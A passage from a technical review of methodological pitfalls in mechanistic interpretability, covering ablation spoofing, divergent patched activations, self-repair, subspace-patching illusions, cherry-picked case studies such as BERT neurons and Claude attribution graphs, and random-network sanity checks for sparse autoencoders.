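Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would give "task" a precise meaning based on the model's internals, but it would also protect a proposed circuit from counterexamples. If the circuit failed on a new phrasing, its defenders could say the phrasing belonged to a different task.

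## Ways ablation and patching mislead

Circuit searches and faithfulness scores depend on replacing activations and measuring how the output changes. But the output may change because the replacement broke something unrelated to the hypothesis, or it may hardly change even though the ablated component was important. Patching can also make a direction look important in a part of the network that seems to contribute nothing to the task.

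### Activations the model would not produce

Suppose an attention head's output along some direction always lies between 4 and 6, and the exact value gives later layers information about the input. Replacing the value with zero removes that information, as intended, but also gives later layers a value far outside the range they were trained on. If the model then fails, the cause could be either the missing information or the out-of-range zero. Random noise creates the same ambiguity because it moves activations in directions in which they barely vary across ordinary inputs.

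Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first kind of damage deletion and the second spoofing. A replacement value can spoof later layers by making the model treat the input as a different one, or by contradicting what other components supply. To reduce spoofing, they set the component to whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x,a),\, M(x))\big].$$

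Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson start $a$ at the component's average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the input can do less expected damage than the best constant, $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less. Resampling uses a different value each time, so its expected damage is an average over those values, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. All these methods remove the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of $a^*$ to spoofing.

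The comparison covered the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The reference method, counterfactual ablation, replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with unrelated names.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's, per cent (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
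| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual sentences | 31.7 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual sentence | 88.9 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100 | 0.907 |

For the median component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with one copied from a matched sentence. Counterfactual ablation does well because the matched sentence shares nearly all its tokens with the original prompt, so the copied activation rarely conflicts with the rest of the network. Li and Janson list Zhang and Nanda's 2024 comparison of patching methods among the studies that recommend counterfactual ablation. However, it requires a matched sentence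 for every prompt, and the copied activation can still carry information about the original prompt.

Optimal ablation can mislead too. Its constant carries no information about any particular prompt but, like the mean, can still encode what all the prompts have in common. The optimization could also pick a value that causes later components to take over the ablated component's work. A small loss under optimal ablation therefore shows that the model can manage this task without the component's prompt-specific information, but not that the component normally does nothing.

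### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Patching can produce unrealistic activations even when the patched values come from real prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of $(1,0)$ with that of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with nearly any other shape, since only a box aligned with the axes contains every such mixture of its points.

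Grant and colleagues then examined three common interventions in language models: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching directions found by a search. All three produced activations that differed from the natural distribution by more than natural samples differ from each other. Grant and colleagues also cite Zhang and Nanda's earlier study, in which the attention patterns of models patched with noise showed signs of divergence.

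An unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix that ignores some direction, moving the activation along that direction has no effect. If later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 3 to 7 has no effect either, even if 7 never occurs alongside the other values. But an edit that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter a layer in between, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

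To show how divergence can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network that takes an activation $h$ with four entries and computes three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two possible activations. The average A activation minus the average B activation is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The intervention adds this difference to each B activation to turn it into an A.

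| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two As: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

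Both edits succeed, but the first succeeds only because it turns on $u_3$, which is off for all four natural activations. A researcher who looked only at the score would think this edit had supplied whatever normally makes the network answer A.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the edit changes the class only through this hidden pathway. Their numbers support this for the first B activation but not for the second, which changes class through $u_1$, a unit that the first A activation also uses. To confirm their conclusion, they move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of the natural A activations, and the network no longer answers A. But for both edited activations, the nearest mixture is the average of the two As, which has a score of zero. The check would therefore reject both edits, including the one that used an ordinary unit. Mean ablation can also mislead, because the average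 of two natural activations can be one that the network never produces and classifies differently from both.

An edit can also look harmless in one context and have unintended effects in another. In an extended version of the network, a further input $c$ favours a third class, C. On natural activations, the network answers C only when $c$ exceeds 1.25. After the edit to the first B activation, this threshold falls to 0.75 because the hidden unit also adds to the score for C. If $c$ is below 0.75 in all the test prompts, the researcher sees only the intended change from B to A. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

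Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent divergence between patched and natural activations. When searching for a direction to patch, they add a penalty for the distance between the patched activation and the average natural activation with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In artificial tasks, directions found with a version of the penalty also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty pulls activations towards an average, which may itself be unnatural, as it was in the small network. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways and that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

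A software library for studying reward models, *reward-lens* (2026), proposes to automate the check. It fits a normal distribution to a component's ordinary activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance. The library flags any activation with $D > 2$ and labels it pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect. Taken literally, that threshold is much too low. In $d$ dimensions, ordinary samples from a normal distribution have a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 8 for an attention head with 64 dimensions, so nearly every natural activation would be flagged. A threshold based on the distances of held-out natural activations would avoid this. The label is also too strong, because an unnatural activation can have a large effect through the model's usual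 pathway, as the second edited B activation did.

### When later components compensate

An ablation can also understate what a component does. Suppose an attention head adds 2 logits to the correct answer. When a researcher ablates it, other heads add 1.5 logits that they did not add before. The answer's logit drops by only 0.5, and the researcher may conclude that the head hardly matters. The backup name movers in the indirect object circuit compensated in this way.

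Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation by comparing two quantities. The first is the head's direct effect, which is what its output contributes to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. Because the final residual stream is a sum of contributions, one can calculate this by multiplying the head's output by the output weights for that token, with the final normalisation held fixed. The second is the change in the logit when the head is ablated and the rest of the network is free to respond. Then

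$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. In the example, this is $-0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$.

The name "self-repair" suggests that other components take over the head's job, but the same numbers can arise without any backup. Rushing and Nanda describe erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. Ablating the earlier component leaves nothing to cancel, so the cancellation stops as well. Both cases fit the example:

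| | Head before ablation | Later component before | Later component after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Erasure | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In both rows, the drop is 0.5 and the measured self-repair is 1.5. With a backup, the head's full 2 logits reached the output in the intact model, so the drop understates its contribution. With erasure, only 0.5 of the head's 2 logits reached the output, so the direct effect overstates its importance. Ablating both components together distinguishes the cases, because the total then falls by 2 with a backup and by 0.5 with erasure.

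Both mechanisms seem to occur in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablates the name movers on the indirect object task and attributes 39 per cent of the resulting self-repair to the two negative heads, which normally lower the scores of names they attend to. It finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on one task, and they may not be specialized for replacing ablated heads.

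McGrath and colleagues (2023) found compensation after ablating whole layers on a set of factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda asked whether it also occurs when a single head is ablated on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens from the model's training data, and ran similar tests on other models. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied widely. On some tokens they barely compensated, and on others the correct answer's logit rose after the ablation. Some heads had large direct effects that showed no clear relation to the change in logit after ablation. A researcher therefore cannot correct for this self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by a standard factor.

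Part of the compensation comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the transformer computes logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 2 of that, and the smaller divisor increases the rest by 5 per cent. The remaining 8 becomes 8.4, so the measured drop is 1.6 instead of 2, although no other component has changed its output.

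How often the divisor shrinks depends on what replaces the ablated head's output. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2 per cent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 90.66 per cent of those tokens when they used activations from other text, on 98.75 per cent when they used the mean, and on all of them when they used zero. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer could raise the correct token's logit when that head had been supporting the token. No attention heads or MLPs came after the ablated head, so they could not have caused the increase.

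In their discussion, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for roughly 30 per cent of self-repair, but their calculation gives a share of the head's direct effect. In the running example, 30 per cent of the direct effect is 0.6 logits, which would be 40 per cent of the self-repair. They also limit each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent, which removes negative values and could raise the average. They describe the figure as a rough indication.

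Self-repair interferes less with finding the main parts of a circuit than with measuring their importance. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they will stand out even if an ablation shows only part of their effect. Components near the cut-off are more easily misclassified, because one with a strong backup may be left out while an equally active one without a backup is kept. Some apparent repair may also be a side effect of putting the model in an unfamiliar state. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the compensation was deliberate, but became more cautious after discovering the role of normalisation.

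### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Activation patching can replace one direction of an activation and leave the rest alone. If $a$ is the activation on the source prompt and $b$ the one on the target prompt, patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$b' = b + (v^\top a - v^\top b)\,v.$$

Patching along a direction $v$ copies the source's component along $v$ into the target. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent. Later layers read only the second, which is 0 on every natural input, so the network does not use the property at this point.

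Take $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (-1,0)$. Patching the whole vector turns $b$ into $(1,0)$, and the output stays the same because the second coordinate is still 0. Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the target's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ and the patch adds $(1,1)$. The result is

$$b' = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

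The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. No natural input produces the patched activation, so Grant and colleagues regard this as one form of divergence.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, shows that patching the wrong subspace can change a network's output exactly as patching the right one does. Its example is a three-unit network that turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit, which carries the signal, makes the network output 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units changes $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

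Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name mover heads a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for a direction carrying this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it changes the model's answers in the intended way. They ran the search on the hidden units of one MLP layer, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and on the residual stream just after that layer. They tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

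The table shows, as percentages, the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name and the share of answers that flipped. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the preference reversed.

| What they patched | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
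| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The part of it that is read | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The part of it that is not read | 0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |

An MLP's hidden units affect the rest of the network only through a matrix that turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the direction's effect disappeared, although that part had no effect by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when they removed the part that the three name movers did not use to direct their attention, and patching the whole residual-stream activation also worked. These results support the residual-stream direction and count against the one in the MLP.

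Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in many MLPs. If an early head sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, every MLP in between receives it too. The MLP's hidden units will usually carry some trace of the signal, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction, including the one that the later head reads. A search can therefore find a direction that combines the trace with an effect on the later head, whether or not the MLP takes part in the task. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find such a direction, and it had a stronger effect than the original. This is the most convincing evidence in the study, because random weights cannot have learned to represent the position of a name.

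They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, and so did patching the direction after removing the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a method that edits facts by making a simple change to an MLP's weights. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

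### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations will generally vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may also have a part that the layer ignores. In their view, the patches reveal facts about how the network represents information, and an interpretability method should be able to find such facts.

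Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects a good direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, so patching along $(0,0,1)$ should count as faithful. The output weights are $(0,2,1)$, so a change along $(0,-1,2)$ has no effect on the output. Removing the part of $(0,0,1)$ that lies along this direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With a target input of 1 and a source input of 5, they calculate that patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80 per cent of the effect.

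The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the direction to that length removes the loss. The rescaled direction is about $(0, 0.894, 0.447)$, the patched activation is $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, and the output is $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the direction, but they claim that this would make the loss even larger.

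However, the three-unit network cannot show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones. It has only one output, which reads only one direction, so the misleading diagonal has the same rescaled remainder and also passes. The two-coordinate example can show the difference, because the part of the diagonal that is read there is the second coordinate. That coordinate is 0 in both prompts, so patching it does nothing.

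Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They had often seen success rates of around 85 per cent in their own work on a larger model. They point out that a reduction in preference can be proportionally large without affecting behaviour. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference is halved, but the answer remains the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal. Three components that each removed nearly half of the preference could reverse it together, even if none could alone.

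Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source prompt's answer. They recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others. That would make a successful patch more informative, but it would not rule out the problem in the indirect object experiment, which appeared even though the MLP direction had been tested on new names and sentences.

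The two sides partly agree. Wu and colleagues accept that this pattern will be common when an MLP lies between two communicating components. In their replication, they also found the signal about name position in the residual stream after the same layer, where patching succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the MLP. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are arbitrary in the three-unit network, because one can rotate the axes that describe its hidden layer so that the supposedly misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They argue that this would be harder in a transformer, because the new axes would have to mix the MLP's hidden units with the residual stream.

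Much of the disagreement is about what a successful patch shows. Moving the activation in this direction does change the answer, and that is a real property of the network. But the result of patching the whole activation is strong evidence against the claim that the MLP normally stores the position of the repeated name and passes it on, whether or not one calls the single-direction patch an illusion.

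### Checking an ablation or patching result

Trying several replacement values helps show whether an ablation does damage by removing information or by introducing unfamiliar activations. If zeroing a head ruins the task but replacing its output with the mean or a matched counterfactual activation does little harm, the model probably relies more on the head's usual output level than on the information that varies across inputs. If all three replacements do similar damage, the replacement values themselves are less likely to be the cause. But self-repair can hide a head's contribution under every replacement, so several small drops in performance do not prove that the head is inactive.

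A researcher can check whether the damage is specific by ablating random components of matched size. For an attention head, these could be other heads in the same layer whose removal changes the residual stream by a similar amount. Matching only the number of heads would not be enough, because a larger change in the stream also affects normalisation more. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026), an audit of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, includes a control of this kind and attributes an apparent specialisation of layers to differences in the tokens being predicted. The pooled effect remained positive in all three models after the edits were made equally large, so unequal edit sizes alone do not explain the effect.

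Random directions are a poor control for a direction found by a search. A random direction rarely connects a signal the model doesn't use to a dormant pathway, whereas a search tries many combinations and keeps one that works. A fairer control repeats the search where the proposed mechanism cannot exist, as Makelov and colleagues did with random MLP weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success in the real model is weak evidence that the model uses the direction.

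Anyone who patches a single direction should also patch the whole activation. If only the single-direction patch has an effect, it may have activated a pathway the model does not normally use. Alternatively, the activation may contain two signals that the model uses but that normally cancel each other, or later components may compensate for the larger patch. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely to be common. Removing the part of the direction that later components do not read helps to test for the unused pathway, and measuring later components before and after the patch helps to detect compensation. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends searching for directions in the residual stream, where earlier components cannot bypass the patch at that token position.

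Reporting direct and total effects together shows when compensation may have occurred. Freezing the normalisation divisor removes the part of the compensation caused by rescaling, and recording each later component's contribution before and after ablation shows which ones responded. But a component with a small direct effect can still be important. The S-inhibition heads influence the answer mainly through the name movers' attention, so their direct effect leaves out most of their influence. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find these heads, measures that indirect influence.

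## Hand-picked examples, missing baselines and overstated wording

A circuit or feature can pass careful ablation tests and still give a misleading picture of the model, because researchers choose which behaviour to explain, which prompts to test it with, and which results to show. Each choice can favour cases that are easier to explain than the rest of what the model does.

Researchers usually study a behaviour that the model performs reliably and that a person could reduce to a few steps. In indirect object identification, for example, GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name, and the solution can be stated in one sentence. Such tasks are good for developing methods, but success on them is weak evidence that the methods will work on behaviour that nobody knows how to program, which is what people most want explained. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts,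 2025) defends the field against its critics but also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter and not only toy ones.

The claim is further limited to the prompts tested, which Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates. Even within that set, the circuit's scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In 2023, after months of work, DeepMind researchers identified a group of components that seemed to carry out a task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

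Cherry-picking usually means selecting which results to show. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a common pitfall, citing Casper's 2023 criticism. Feature visualisation is a clear example. Researchers compute an image that activates a neuron in an image classifier as strongly as possible. Some published images seem to show something recognisable, such as whiskers, but according to AI Frontiers, images that nobody has hand-picked are often too strange to match to any concept.

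Early circuit work on image classifiers had a related weakness. Researchers picked out a few neurons that seemed to detect a feature such as curves, and explained how the connections between them might produce that response. A large network has so many neurons and connections that some groups will fit a plausible explanation by chance. If researchers chose a group because it fit an explanation, that fit is poor evidence for the explanation, which needs a separate test that wasn't used to choose the group.

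### A BERT neuron on three collections of text

To label a neuron, researchers often read the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for a shared pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this with several collections of text. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and took the final-layer activation at a special token often used to summarize the whole sentence. They treated each of the activation's 768 entries as a neuron.

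The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Each set contained either the top sentences for a random neuron, the top sentences along a random direction, or random sentences.

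| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern, per cent | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80 | 6.80 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 | 5.05 |

The annotators agreed on a pattern far less often in random sentences than in a neuron's top sentences, so the patterns were real. But the top sentences for a random direction through the activations showed patterns just as often as those for a neuron. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning.

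Each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the study's four collections, two of which came from Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they annotated 25 neurons, but their counts for the four collections add up to only 25 sets of sentences. If they examined the same neurons on several collections, the average comes from fewer than 25 neurons.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the change in a direction's apparent theme between text collections mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences about similar things lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a theme. The collections also occupy different regions, which a linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along the same direction in another collection therefore have different neighbours and a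 different theme.

A neuron could still have one consistent meaning alongside these local themes. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested for this by checking whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection, 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, but only about 6 per cent showed a trend in the same direction in both the novels and the first Wikipedia collection. If trends in the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 3 per cent. Some meaning seems to carry over between collections, but most of the trends do not.

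Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to this advice in a study of neurons that promote one particular next token. Its prompts come from the Pile, a large dataset made up of many smaller ones, and the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two of these. That rules out labels that fit only one source, though two sources is still a weak test. The study also does not establish what the neurons do when they are less than maximally active, which is most of the time.

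### Attribution graphs for Claude

Anthropic's attribution graphs are a more recent case, and their developers disclose how they selected examples. An attribution graph traces how a model gets from one prompt to one output. *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

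They first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million SAE-like features. For each prompt, they keep the original attention patterns fixed and add error terms to correct for what the replacement fails to reproduce. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, discard the weak contributions, and group related features by hand. The resulting graph describes the replacement, so they treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by changing the corresponding features in Claude itself.

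One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that Claude identifies the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contains a more direct route to the answer.

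In another case, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Claude ended that line in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a separate test, they suppressed both features and activated one for "green". This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

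Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". Even in these cases, they believe they have described only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

The figure of a quarter is an informal estimate of how often researchers were satisfied, so it does not measure how common any mechanism is. The study of poems does not establish how common planning is either. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems. They suggest that Claude may not always plan, or that the replacement model may lack features for some of the words it plans. Claude could therefore be planning in about half of those poems or in all of them.

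The tool can also give a misleading picture of the mechanisms. Its graphs are readable when a computation passes through a few strong features with obvious labels, but not when it is spread over thousands of weak contributions. If researchers publish only the readable graphs, the model will look simpler than it is. Lindsey and colleagues try to counter this by stressing how complex the full graphs are and how much their diagrams leave out.

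"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its case studies as existence proofs and states that the same mechanisms are not guaranteed to operate elsewhere. But its introduction states that Claude "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps", which is a claim about frequency that a set of selected successes cannot support.

### What a single case can establish

Case studies can be justified even when researchers could do more, because one case is enough to show that something happens. For example, a single poem in which careful tests show a model planning ahead refutes the claim that language models never plan and choose each word only when they reach it. This holds however many poems the researchers discarded before finding it, as long as the evidence for the chosen poem is sound.

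Testing many cases and keeping only those that passed would weaken the evidence, because some would pass by luck. To avoid this, Lindsey and colleagues tried to choose which cases to study before running the interventions, and they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. However, part of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions is automatic. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer are bound to match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in Claude's output.

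Lindsey and colleagues also defend their approach by comparing interpretability to biology, where description came before many theoretical advances. A researcher cannot measure how often a mechanism occurs before anyone has thought of it. The team expects that forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and says that simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test it. It therefore seems sensible to use a few graphs to discover that the model can plan a rhyme, then a simpler test to look for planning in a random sample of poems.

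A sample becomes necessary once the claim includes a word such as "usually", "most" or "rarely", or compares two models. The same is true of a claim that something does not occur, which is what a safety auditor would like to make. Suppose that a harmful mechanism operates on a share $f$ of prompts, and that a method detects it with probability $d$ when it does. The probability of finding nothing in $n$ randomly chosen prompts is

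$$(1 - fd)^n.$$

If the method never misses, finding nothing in 100 prompts is good evidence that $f$ is below about 3 per cent, because a higher value would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. If the method detects only one case in four, the limit rises to about 12 per cent. Hand-picked prompts give no such limit, because they are not a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use. Lindsey and colleagues see a very significant likelihood that their own method would miss an important safety-relevant computation, so they conclude that finding no problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

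Critics of interpretability can also hand-pick examples. AI Frontiers reviews disappointments, including feature visualisation, the BERT neurons and SAEs, and concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Potts replies with a list of successes, including cases where researchers used studies of network internals to improve image classifiers and newer kinds of language model. These examples show that interpretability sometimes fails and sometimes works, but because both lists are selective, neither can show how often its findings hold up.

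### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Random sampling removes one source of bias, but a high average score can still mislead if a meaningless object would score as well. Hewitt and Liang demonstrated this for probes, which did almost as well on an untrained recurrent network as on the trained one. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, have the same problem. AI Frontiers recounts that these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the classifier with random values.

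In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to SAEs by training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. In a third, they used the model's weights from before training.

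An SAE has too many features for people to label by hand, so Heap and colleagues used a common automated procedure. A language model reads passages in which a feature fires and writes an explanation of what the feature detects. It then reads passages with some tokens marked and predicts, using only the explanation, whether the feature fires on those tokens. Heap and colleagues scored these predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE, which ruled out cherry-picking features.

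On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar. Heap and colleagues included a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so the model had no consistent information about which token it was reading. Explanations for this control scored close to chance, so the procedure does not give high scores to everything. The trained and random versions were also easier to tell apart in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

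Random networks can get high scores because a transformer with random weights still gives each word its own embedding and carries it along the residual stream. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on "dog", and the explanation "the word dog" predicts almost perfectly where it fires. The explanation is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

To look for this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

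$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

which is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and rises as the activity spreads. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. So the SAEs did find something different in the trained networks, which the standard scores failed to register. High entropy is not proof of abstraction, however, since it was also consistently high in the control with inconsistent embeddings.

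In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. One baseline fixed the decoder at random directions and trained only the encoder. A second fixed the encoder's directions instead and trained the rest. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, trained the decoder's directions but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

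They compared these with fully trained SAEs, mainly on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Baselines with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

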